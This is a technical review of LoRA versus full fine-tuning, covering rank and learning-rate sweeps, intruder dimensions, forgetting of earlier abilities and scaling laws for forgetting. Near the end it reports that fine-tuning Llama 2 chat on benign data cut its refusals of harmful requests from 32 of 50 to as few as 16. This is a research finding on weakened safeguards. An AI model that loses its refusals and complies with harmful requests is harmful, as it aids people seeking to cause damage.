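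A result this consistent is very unlikely to be chance, even though the comparisons share datasets and model families. It is compatible with the matching curves from Thinking Machines, since a gap of a few thousandths of a nat would be hard to see on a plot of loss against steps.

The data may have suited LoRA. A model wrote each training answer, an evaluator graded it, and the model revised it until it passed. These answers are consistent with one another and may be easier for an adapter to learn than a mixture of replies by many people. O'Neill and colleagues work for Baseten, which sells fine-tuning. The datasets belong to Baseten's customers, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments.

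A second sweep varied the rank. It used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the leasing and docs data, again with 5,000 examples, one epoch and α = 32.

| Rank | Validation loss compared with rank 64, in nats |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 to 0.010 higher |
| 16 | 0.003 to 0.006 higher |
| 32 | 0.001 to 0.003 higher |
| 128 | between 0.0008 lower and 0.0004 higher |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that useful capacity levels off at about rank 64, but the bit counting in the previous section suggests that capacity is the wrong explanation. By that estimate, a rank-8 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 48 million bits. The docs data contains about 15 million bits (15 million answer tokens at the usual loss), and the leasing data about 1 million. Rank 8 did worse on both datasets even though it had more than enough capacity for either.

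The learning rate is another possible explanation. O'Neill and colleagues kept it at 0.001, the best value for rank 64, and did not sweep it jointly with rank. This is reasonable because the best learning rate barely depends on rank when the multiplier is α/r. But Thinking Machines found that it still varied by a factor of less than two between ranks 4 and 512, and an error approaching that size might matter here. Early in training, changing α has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, and at rank 64, halving α raised the loss by 0.002 to 0.008 nats, while doubling it raised the loss by 0.001 to 0.004. A rank-8 adapter whose learning rate was wrong by a factor of two could therefore have a loss higher by nearly as much as the table shows, and the sweep can't separate that increase from the effect of rank itself.

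### When a higher rank pays off

On harder tasks with more data, a rank above 8 can bring a clear gain. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100,000 mathematics examples at rank 8 with α = 16. At the best of eight learning rates, the model reached 75.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The study then raised the rank to 128, once with α = 256, which keeps the multiplier at 2, and once with α = 16, which cuts it to 0.125.

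| Learning rate | GSM8K accuracy at rank 128, α = 256 | GSM8K accuracy at rank 128, α = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.0% | 61.9% |
| 0.00002 | 72.4% | 66.5% |
| 0.00005 | 75.0% | 72.9% |
| 0.0001 | 76.6% | 71.7% |
| 0.0002 | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| 0.0005 | 1.3% | 76.1% |

The best learning rate at rank 8 was 0.0001. Keeping that rate and α = 16 at rank 128 lowers accuracy by almost 4 points, which could be mistaken for evidence that high ranks do harm. Raising α to 256 turns the drop into a gain of 1 point. Raising the learning rate to 0.0005 while keeping α at 16 achieves most of that gain, but raising both ruins the model.

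On HumanEval, a set of about 160 programming problems, the best score rose from 48.0% at rank 8 to 51.3% at rank 128 with α = 256. At rank 128 with α = 16, the best score was only 48.6%. That score came at the highest learning rate in the sweep, so a higher learning rate might have done better.

These gains are modest given the size of the tests. One point on GSM8K is about 14 questions, and 3.3 points on HumanEval is about 5 problems. Each setting had only one training run. *Learning Rate Matters* likewise found that rank had only subtle effects once the learning rate was well tuned.

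*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) provides better evidence, with a learning-rate sweep at every rank from 2 to 512 and three runs averaged for each result. The experiments used Llama 2-7B, an older model, and set α = 2r. At high ranks, the GSM8K score kept rising with the Adam optimiser but began to fall with Muon, an optimiser that gives each update a nearly equal size in every direction.

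The cost of staying at rank 8 depended heavily on the task:

| Training data | Test score, LoRA at rank 8 | Test score, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.6% | 61.7% |
| Code | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| General instructions | 67.4% | 67.5% |

In the last row, Qu and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested common-sense reasoning, which the model could mostly do already. The gap was largest for code, which Llama 2 wrote badly, so it had the most to learn there. Each of the three datasets had at least 50,000 examples, ten times as many as the software company has.

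A higher rank can also lower the training loss with little improvement on new examples. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) covers ranks 1 to 512 on two classification tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the training loss fell by half between rank 1 and rank 512, but test accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.1%. On MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, test accuracy rose at every increase in rank, from 60.4% to 66.9%, with no levelling off at 64. The MNLI result needs some caution, because Qu and colleagues reached 86% on the same task with a rank-8 adapter on T5-Base, a small language model. The model in the rank sweep was still far below that accuracy, and an adapter on a better-suited model might need a much lower rank.

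For 5,000 short replies in a uniform style, none of this gives the company a strong reason to go beyond rank 64.

### What a hundredth of a nat is worth

Most of the differences in the customer-data sweeps are smaller than 0.01 nats per token. O'Neill and colleagues group together all learning rates whose loss is within 0.01 nats of the best. A model whose loss is 0.01 higher gives the correct tokens about 1% less probability on average, because e⁻⁰·⁰¹ is 0.99. If the difference is spread evenly over a reply, no customer will notice it. By comparison, keeping the recommended LoRA learning rate constant instead of lowering it during training raised the loss by an average of 0.045 nats, more than four times the largest penalty for using rank 8.

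It is hard to tell whether so small a gap affects the quality of the answers. O'Neill and colleagues had a model grade the answers from 224 of their runs, using criteria built with the customers. For a given model, dataset and training method, runs with a lower loss generally got higher grades. But some of these runs used learning rates far from the best, which spread the losses out. In two groups of runs whose losses were close together, loss and grade were almost unrelated. The test sets were also small. With 200 prompts, a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points.

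They did not grade any of the models from the rank sweep. But in separate runs of different lengths, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on the graded tasks, or better, so full fine-tuning's small advantage in loss did not lead to better answers.

A model can also get the first word wrong even when the average gap is small, as in the earlier example of "Thank". A gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1.67 nats over a 167-token support reply. If the first token accounted for all of it, the probability of the correct opening could drop from 0.9 to 0.17.

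These sweeps measure how well a model fits new data, not whether the new behaviour has displaced the old. The held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so the loss does not measure behaviour on other kinds of request. Even on familiar requests, it tests the old behaviour only weakly, because the model predicts each token from the correct reply up to that point. If the correct reply begins "Restart the router", a chat model is unlikely to add a greeting after those words, whether or not fine-tuning has changed its tendency to open with one. Only the first few tokens of each reply test that tendency.

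## What LoRA and full fine-tuning do to the weights

Two fine-tuned models can have the same validation loss but very different weights. The difference in weights may not affect how they handle the company's support tickets, but it can change how they handle other inputs.

### Reading a weight change

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

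Each piece works like a rank-1 adapter, with an input pattern v, an output pattern u and a strength set by the singular value σ. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. The pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest, so the first few capture the matrix's strongest effects.

The SVD splits a weight change ΔW into separate rank-1 adjustments, showing how many there are and how large each one is. The squared norm of ΔW is often called its energy. The r largest adjustments add up to the closest rank-r approximation of ΔW, so no rank-r matrix can capture a larger share of its energy.

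Counting the pieces that matter is harder. Suppose a change has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. Its rank is 101. Its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, is 200/100, or 2. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the pieces' shares. If the shares come from the squared singular values, as in the work of Kazakov and Javat, the effective rank is 20. If they come from the singular values themselves, it is 89. Many small adjustments can therefore make the effective rank large, and figures from different papers may not be comparable.

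### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, applied SVD to whole weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They took the singular vectors for the ten largest singular values of each fine-tuned matrix and measured their cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

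After full fine-tuning, nearly every singular vector of the weight matrix had a close match in the original matrix, but after LoRA, some of the top-ranked singular vectors resembled none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues define an "intruder dimension" as a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

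When LLaMA2-7B was trained on code or mathematics, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256. In RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model that classifies text, they appeared consistently at ranks up to 16. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. The contrast with full fine-tuning was weaker for code, where the two methods produced similar numbers of intruders across whole matrices instead of just the top ten pieces.

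An intruder can arise if, for example, the largest singular value of W is 5 and an adapter adds a single piece of size 8 in a new direction. That piece becomes the largest in the combined matrix. If training instead spreads the same total squared size over 1,000 equal pieces, each has a size of about 0.25. These pieces are too small to become the largest, and the original pieces shift only slightly.

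Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, use only the singular values of the original matrix to predict how large a new piece must be to create an intruder. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices they scanned. After full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the largest new piece was typically less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA does not always cross the threshold either. With the same recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B and in none of those in OLMo-2-7B.

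*VeFA* (2025) objects that reordering the singular vectors lowers the cosine similarity between vectors at matching positions, even if the model has forgotten nothing. The definition above avoids this problem because it compares each new vector with every old one. But when several of the original singular vectors have nearly equal singular values, a small change can blend them into combinations that don't closely resemble any of them, so the number of intruders doesn't directly measure damage.

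### Forgetting at equal task performance

LoRA may forget less than full fine-tuning simply because it learns less. To test this, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks until the two methods had similar accuracy. On every task, full fine-tuning raised the loss on text like the model's original training data more than LoRA did. Accuracy matched closely on some tasks, such as MNLI, but on one task the rank-64 adapter was almost 4 points behind full fine-tuning.

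LoRA can also forget more than full fine-tuning, as it did at the highest learning rates in a sweep at rank 8 on MNLI. Higher LoRA learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.97. Intruder dimensions had no significant correlation with test accuracy, so an engineer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the forgetting. LoRA's advantage therefore depends on its settings. Because the comparison included only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, it doesn't show which method forgets less when engineers tune both to preserve old abilities.

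The effect of rank is also hard to isolate. In the RoBERTa experiments, intruders mostly disappeared by rank 64 when α was 2r. But Shuttleworth and colleagues held α times the learning rate constant, so the learning rate at rank 64 was 1/64 of the rate at rank 1. At such a low rate, A stays close to its random starting values, which keeps the correction spread over many directions. In a separate test, freezing A and training only B sharply reduced the number of intruders. With α fixed at 8, intruders appeared at every rank and forgetting was worse. The lower learning rate may therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of high rank.

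To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed them after training. They took the largest intruder in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ:

W′ = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension. The table shows percentage changes from the unaltered fine-tuned model for LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics. Forgetting here means the rise in loss on pretraining text.

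| LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |

At rank 256, shrinking the intruder dimensions reduced forgetting by a third with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task. At rank 16, the same shrinking reduced that accuracy by 15%, so the intruder dimensions there also helped with the new task.

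As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank neighbouring pieces that came from the original model, and forgetting increased. This control is weak because fine-tuning added the intruders, so shrinking one partly undoes the fine-tuning, which could reduce forgetting regardless of where the intruder lay.

Xie and Alanwar ran a better test. They strengthened a rank-256 adapter on Mistral-7B, first only in the matrices past the intruder threshold and then only in the others, adding the same total norm each time. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the matrices past the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened the others. On Qwen and Llama models, strengthening the matrices past the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as strengthening the others. Intruders seem to cause forgetting, but how much depends on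 the model.

The easiest remedy may be a lower learning rate. When Xie and Alanwar halved it for the Mistral adapter, the share of matrices past the threshold fell from 91% to 27%. Fine-tuning then raised perplexity by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and accuracy on school word problems was no worse.

Repeated fine-tuning makes intruders a bigger problem. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task, and each task added its own intruders. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks. If the software company retrains its model every month, training a new adapter from the original chat model each time would be safer than repeatedly merging adapters into the same weights.

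### A task on which LoRA did much worse

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, argue that some tasks need more directions than a practical adapter has. They trained models to follow a procedure, such as booking a trip, through a whole conversation. The procedure was a flowchart whose branches depended on the customer's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example conversations that followed different paths through the flowchart. The fine-tuned models never saw the flowchart and had to learn the procedure from these examples.

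The travel and Zoom support flowcharts each had 14 steps, and the insurance claims flowchart had 55 steps and 2,381 possible paths. The travel experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 1,912 training conversations, and the other two used Qwen3-8B with 6,264 and 2,700. In each test, Claude played 200 customers and then scored the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 scored them again as a check.

On travel booking, task success was 2.50 at rank 16, 2.54 at rank 32, 2.44 at rank 64 and 2.10 at rank 128, compared with 4.11 for full fine-tuning. At least 95% of the LoRA conversations reached an ending, but many skipped steps or reached the wrong ending. The table compares the three procedures, with GPT-4.1's scores in brackets.

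| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.54 (3.64) | 2.10 (3.10) | 4.11 (4.32) |
| Zoom support | 3.99 (4.34) | 4.14 (4.43) | 4.50 (4.56) |
| Insurance | 1.90 (3.15) | 2.10 (3.33) | 4.47 (4.17) |

Both judges scored full fine-tuning higher in every comparison, so the direction of the result is fairly certain. The size of the gap is less certain, since at rank 32 on travel it is 1.57 points in Claude's scores and 0.68 in GPT-4.1's. Claude also wrote the training conversations and played the customers, so the main scores depend heavily on one model.

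Dennis and colleagues then took the SVD of the weight changes from full fine-tuning. The mean effective rank was 888 for travel, 761 for Zoom and 1,026 for insurance. The 128 largest components accounted for 42.5%, 50.8% and 43.0% of the energy, respectively, but only 27 to 30% in the travel model's MLP layers. They conclude that a rank-128 adapter cannot represent what the task requires, whatever its learning rate or optimiser.

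### Did the task need so many directions?

The SVD result limits how closely an adapter can copy one particular weight change, but other weight changes might produce the same behaviour. Full fine-tuning isn't biased toward low-rank weight changes. The gradient for a matrix is a sum of one rank-1 term per token, so a batch can change the weights in thousands of directions. Adam then rescales each entry separately, which usually raises the rank further. Some components of the resulting weight change may have almost no effect, because the inputs in these conversations barely match their input patterns.

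Full fine-tuning also produces high-rank changes when the task does not need them. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured effective ranks above 400, out of a possible 768, after full fine-tuning of RoBERTa on MNLI. A rank-1 adapter reached 86.8% accuracy on that task, and full fine-tuning reached 87.5%. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its changes over about 345 to 385 directions in models where LoRA had reached similar task performance. So the high effective ranks in the procedure experiments would probably have appeared whether or not the task needed them.

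The share of energy is also a poor predictor of the scores. Between rank 16 and rank 128, the share an adapter could capture on travel rose from 16.6% to 42.5%, while task success fell from 2.50 to 2.10. On Zoom, rank 32 could capture at most 28.8% and scored 3.99.

A more direct test would be to keep only the 128 largest components of the full fine-tuning change in each weight matrix and test the model on the same conversations. *Optimal Singular Damage* (2025) describes this kind of truncation as a way to compress fine-tuned models. If the truncated model still scored about 4, the task would need at most 128 directions per matrix. A failure would be less conclusive, because training might still find a different rank-128 solution that works.

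The losses also suggest that the adapter didn't simply lack capacity. On held-out travel conversations, the rank-32 adapter reached a loss of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for full fine-tuning. Its loss was also lower on the last four turns, where the correct reply depends most on what came before. Dennis and colleagues take this to mean that the adapter learned surface patterns of wording but not the procedure. That is possible, and the lower loss rules out too little training as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the adapter lacked room for the procedure.

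The LoRA model may instead have trained for too long. Its loss was lowest after three epochs and then rose, but training ran for 20. Dennis and colleagues tested the full fine-tuning checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, but they don't specify which LoRA checkpoint they tested. If it was the last one, the loss of 0.81 and the score of 2.54 come from different checkpoints.

The learning rate could also explain why the scores fell. Dennis and colleagues used 0.0002 at every rank, with α = 2r, but under the rule from Chen and colleagues, the best rate for that choice of α is 2.8 times lower at rank 128 than at rank 16.

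It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because rank 16 did badly too. The learning rate of 0.0002 may not have been too high, either. In O'Neill and colleagues' customer-data sweeps, the best setting was 0.001 with α = 32, which the same rule converts to about 0.00035 at rank 128 with α = 256. *Learning Rate Matters* also cites an earlier joint sweep of α and the learning rate in which α = 2r did best. But O'Neill and colleagues' sweeps ran for one epoch, and a rate that is safe for one epoch can do damage over 20. Only a learning-rate sweep at each rank, scored on complete conversations, could settle the question.

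O'Neill and colleagues found no such gap on their graded customer tasks, but they used a different kind of test. They had the model write only the final reply, after a correct conversation up to that point. Dennis and colleagues had it conduct the whole conversation, so one wrong turn could spoil everything that followed. A model that handles each turn correctly 99% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time will look similar on single replies, but over 20 turns the first has an 82% chance of making no mistakes and the second only 36%.

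Full fine-tuning is worth testing if the software company's model must guide customers through a long procedure. The results give little reason to expect a similar gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA on single replies in a house style.

### Adapters that use few of their directions

LoRA adapters often don't use all the directions they have, which suggests that a lack of directions isn't what makes LoRA fall short. In *PoLAR*, Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained rank-32 adapters on Llama-2-7B and found stable ranks as low as 1.06, which means a single direction holds 94% of the energy (the sum of squared singular values).

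Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, trained RoBERTa models with adapters of every rank from 1 to the full width of the layer, and chose the best learning rate for each configuration. The stable rank of the weight change grew much more slowly than the nominal rank, and the tuning makes a bad learning rate a less likely explanation.

Kazakov and Javat found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, measuring effective ranks of 4.7, 13.8 and 18.0 for adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256. A higher effective rank did not guarantee a better model, since the rank-256 adapter was among those that failed. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that even the gradients of the adapter matrices had an effective rank near 1. In its experiments, forgetting was nearly the same from rank 1 to rank 32 when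 successive tasks used sufficiently different directions.

Researchers disagree about whether this concentration is a fault. Lion and colleagues regard it as wasted capacity. Their alternative adapter, which forces the directions apart, improved results on several benchmarks. Awofeso and colleagues think LoRA works well because its changes stay concentrated. In their experiments, validation accuracy fell once the stable rank of the whole fine-tuned matrix moved too far from that of the original.

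The smaller directions in a weight change may matter even when its stable rank is low, because a tiny change can alter how a reply begins. An engineer would have to remove those directions and retest the model to know whether they do.

### Is full fine-tuning just LoRA at a very high rank?

As Hu and colleagues observed, LoRA at full rank can represent roughly the same weight changes as full fine-tuning. By then it has lost its main advantage, since an adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix already trains as many numbers as the matrix contains at rank 2,048. Training also takes a different path. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate η, one step of full fine-tuning changes the matrix by

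−ηG,

while one step of LoRA changes it by approximately

−η(α/r)²(GAᵀA + BBᵀG).

The extra factors make the step larger in directions where A and B are already large. A direction that becomes large early therefore tends to grow faster than the rest, which may be why adapters concentrate their changes in so few directions. A higher rank makes more directions available but does not remove this effect. Adam changes the step sizes, but it still updates A and B separately instead of updating the full matrix.

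At rank 768, LoRA puts no limit on the rank of the change to RoBERTa's weights, so it can represent the full fine-tuning solution. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-768 adapters on MNLI, the adapters' effective ranks were above 100 with α = 2r and below 50 with α fixed at 8, compared with above 400 for full fine-tuning. Neither setting reproduced the full fine-tuning solution.

High-rank LoRA can resemble full fine-tuning in other respects. LLaMA2-7B had no intruder dimensions after training with a rank-2,048 adapter, and its singular vectors matched the original ones about as well as they did after full fine-tuning. In the Thinking Machines sweeps, the loss curves of the two methods almost coincided.

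Full fine-tuning therefore differs from LoRA even at a very high rank. The validation loss of a well-tuned high-rank adapter is a reasonable estimate of the loss full fine-tuning would reach, but the adapter is a less reliable guide to what full fine-tuning would make the model forget or how the model would behave over a long conversation.

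## How much of its earlier ability a model loses

Forgetting little is an advantage for LoRA only if the model has learned the new task about as well as it would have with full fine-tuning.

### Forgetting in code and in mathematics

Most later studies of this question respond to Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B, a pretrained-only model, on code and on mathematics. In some runs they continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages. In others they instruction-tuned the model (SFT on questions and answers) for 1 to 16 epochs on 73 million tokens of programming problems or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and swept the learning rate for both methods.

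The table gives the average accuracy on their three old-task benchmarks after 16 epochs of instruction tuning. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Method | Old tasks after training on code | Old tasks after training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.609 | 0.596 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.509 | 0.568 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.517 | 0.567 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.414 | 0.559 |

Full fine-tuning on code left the model scoring not far above chance on tests of its earlier abilities. When the training data was mathematics, the differences between methods were small, and LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

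The lower ranks also learned less. After four epochs on code, ranks 16 and 64 scored 0.358 and 0.417 on HumanEval, while rank 256 scored 0.498. Full fine-tuning reached its best score, 0.497, after eight epochs. In continued pretraining, even rank 256 fell short of full fine-tuning, scoring 0.203 on GSM8K compared with 0.293.

The 16-epoch figures for code exaggerate the practical cost of full fine-tuning, since an engineer would have stopped at eight epochs. It is more informative to compare checkpoints that learned about the same amount:

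| Training | Checkpoint | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | LoRA, rank 256, 4 epochs | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| | Full fine-tuning, 8 epochs | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Code, continued pretraining | LoRA, rank 256, 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
| | Full fine-tuning, 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | LoRA, rank 256, 4 epochs | 0.625 | 0.599 |
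| | Full fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | LoRA, rank 256, 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |
| | Full fine-tuning, 4 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |

LoRA did better on code, by a wide margin in instruction tuning. On mathematics, full fine-tuning learned more without forgetting more.

One possible reason is that mathematics problems in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is, so the model has to move less. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) suggests the same explanation for its finding that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused about equal forgetting. Its models could already translate well before fine-tuning.

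Training length matters too. Biderman and colleagues also trained models on a general mixture of 326,000 conversations, problems and other examples. After two epochs, full fine-tuning scored 0.660 on the old tasks and the LoRA models scored 0.649 to 0.653. After six epochs, full fine-tuning had fallen to 0.621, while LoRA at rank 16 scored 0.657. Full fine-tuning had learned the new material best at two epochs, so LoRA's advantage appeared only after an engineer should have stopped full fine-tuning.

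### Scaling laws for forgetting

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, looked for a formula that predicts forgetting from the number of trained parameters and the number of steps. Starting from Llama 2 7B chat, Kalajdzievski trained adapters of rank 8 to 256 on either OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, or 100 news articles newer than the model. Each run took 260 steps with a batch size of 32 and repeated no examples.

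Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by having the starting model predict each next token in a set of Wikipedia articles, then computing the fine-tuned model's loss on those predictions. This detects changes that benchmark scores can miss. After a short run on OpenOrca, accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave the same answer as before on just 67.2% of them, losing some correct answers and gaining others.

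Forgetting, F, turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the loss L on the new data:

F = s − c · L

The constant c was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles. So on OpenOrca, every 0.1 nats of improvement on the new data came with about 0.17 nats of forgetting, almost regardless of rank. The line explained 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for OpenOrca and 97.4% for the news articles.

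A second formula predicts forgetting from the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of steps, N:

F = S − C · [(a/P)ᵘ + (b/N)ᵛ]ʷ

The other letters are fitted constants. As P or N grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises towards the limit S. For OpenOrca, u is 0.035 and v is 0.147, so the number of parameters has a much weaker effect than the number of steps. With the published constants, doubling the training from 130 to 260 steps at rank 8 adds about 0.049 nats of forgetting, and multiplying the rank by 32, from 8 to 256, adds about 0.045 nats at 260 steps. The constants for the news articles give a similar result.

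Even this small effect of rank may be partly due to larger updates at higher ranks. Kalajdzievski used a multiplier of 1/√r, where r is the rank. At a given learning rate, this makes the first updates about 5.7 times as large at rank 256 as at rank 8.

Kalajdzievski concludes that neither stopping early nor choosing another rank can avoid forgetting, because models that fit the new data equally well will have forgotten about the same amount. Full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 1,000 and 2,500 roughly followed the same line relating fit to forgetting. But two models trained by different methods can fit the new data equally well and still differ in how much they have forgotten. Training only the top three layers caused more forgetting than the line predicted, as did IA3, which trains about a million numbers to rescale activations. With these other methods included, the line explained only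 19% of the variation, while the formula with P and N explained 87%.

### Does LoRA protect the prior or just learn less?

Suppose a LoRA model scores 70 on a new task and 60 on old ones, while a fully fine-tuned model scores 75 and 55. LoRA itself may protect earlier abilities, or the LoRA model may have forgotten less only because it learned less of the new task. To find out, engineers can repeat full fine-tuning at lower learning rates, save checkpoints along the way, and find one that also scores 70 on the new task. If that checkpoint scores 60 on the old tasks, LoRA offered no extra protection, but if it scores 57, LoRA preserved some ability that full fine-tuning lost.

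A large difference in forgetting can be misleading if one method learned less in the first place. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small text classifier, on several tasks in turn. Average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 points with LoRA. But full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because the model trained with LoRA had learned much less from each task.

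Shuttleworth and colleagues matched accuracy on the new task more closely and still found that LoRA forgot less, though they used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried a range of learning rates and saved checkpoints during each run. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

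Models trained with higher LoRA ranks usually forget more over a fixed number of epochs, but Liu and colleagues found that they generally forgot less than lower-rank models that had learned the same amount.

Their explanation starts from the fact that pretraining ends near a minimum of the pretraining loss, where the gradient is close to zero. For a small weight change Δ, the rise in that loss is then approximately

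½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A change along a flat direction does little harm, and a change of the same size along a steep one can do a lot. Liu and colleagues argue that the optimiser used in pretraining influences which directions are flat, so fine-tuning with the same optimiser tends to do less damage. In their experiments, full fine-tuning had this advantage only when it used the same kind of optimiser as pretraining.

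The study does not overturn LoRA's best result. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B only on mathematics, where the earlier comparison already favoured full fine-tuning. Their test on code used GPT-2-small, which has about 124 million parameters. It is still unknown whether a lower learning rate would have closed the large gap on code at 7 billion parameters.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, provide another comparison, this time with chat models. They trained on 5,000 invented news passages and then asked questions about them. At first they used one learning rate for both methods, chosen to give the best score on the new facts. They then looked for a full fine-tuning run that learned as much as possible while losing no more than about 5 points each on instruction following, mathematics and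 code. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Model | New facts | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, first learning rate | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |

LoRA has no advantage over full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate on any of the four measures, although it seems to protect the model very well when compared with the first full fine-tuning run. The result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, however, LoRA learned more of the new facts (45.0 against 38.5) and forgot about as much overall, and on Qwen3-8B it learned slightly less but followed instructions better. LoRA did not get its own learning-rate search, so a well-tuned adapter might have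 done better.

The choice of adapter involves the same trade-off. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tuned each method for the new task and found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. But DoRA, a variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, scored higher on average than LoRA on the new task in 10 of 14 comparisons.

When engineers choose training settings only for performance on the new task, a model usually loses less of its earlier ability with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Most of that advantage disappears if they lower the learning rate of full fine-tuning to preserve old abilities, except possibly on code. The software company should therefore not count on a low rank to preserve the chat model's other abilities.

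### Post-training abilities are the most fragile

Biderman and colleagues started from a pretrained-only model, so their results provide little evidence about abilities that come from post-training. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that these were the abilities their chat models lost. Post-training had raised Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score from 57.2 to 80.7, and full fine-tuning on the news passages lowered it to 65.8. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, post-training had added only 1.2 points, and fine-tuning lowered the score by 1.9.

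Across seven benchmarks, the gain from post-training and the later loss correlated at 0.83 to 0.98 for three of the models and at 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The gain and the loss are both differences from the same chat-model score, so random error in that score would raise the correlation, but it can't explain changes of 15 or 20 points. Qwen3-8B's scores also moved back towards the pretrained model's where that meant an improvement. On a set of reasoning puzzles, post-training had lowered its score from 56.5 to 47.4, and fine-tuning on the unrelated news passages raised it to 53.9.

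A model can also lose some of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Kalajdzievski checked replies to 50 such requests by hand. Llama 2 chat refused 32 of them before fine-tuning. With a rank-8 adapter, it refused 24 after fine-tuning on the news articles and 16 after fine-tuning on OpenOrca. Neither dataset was designed to teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

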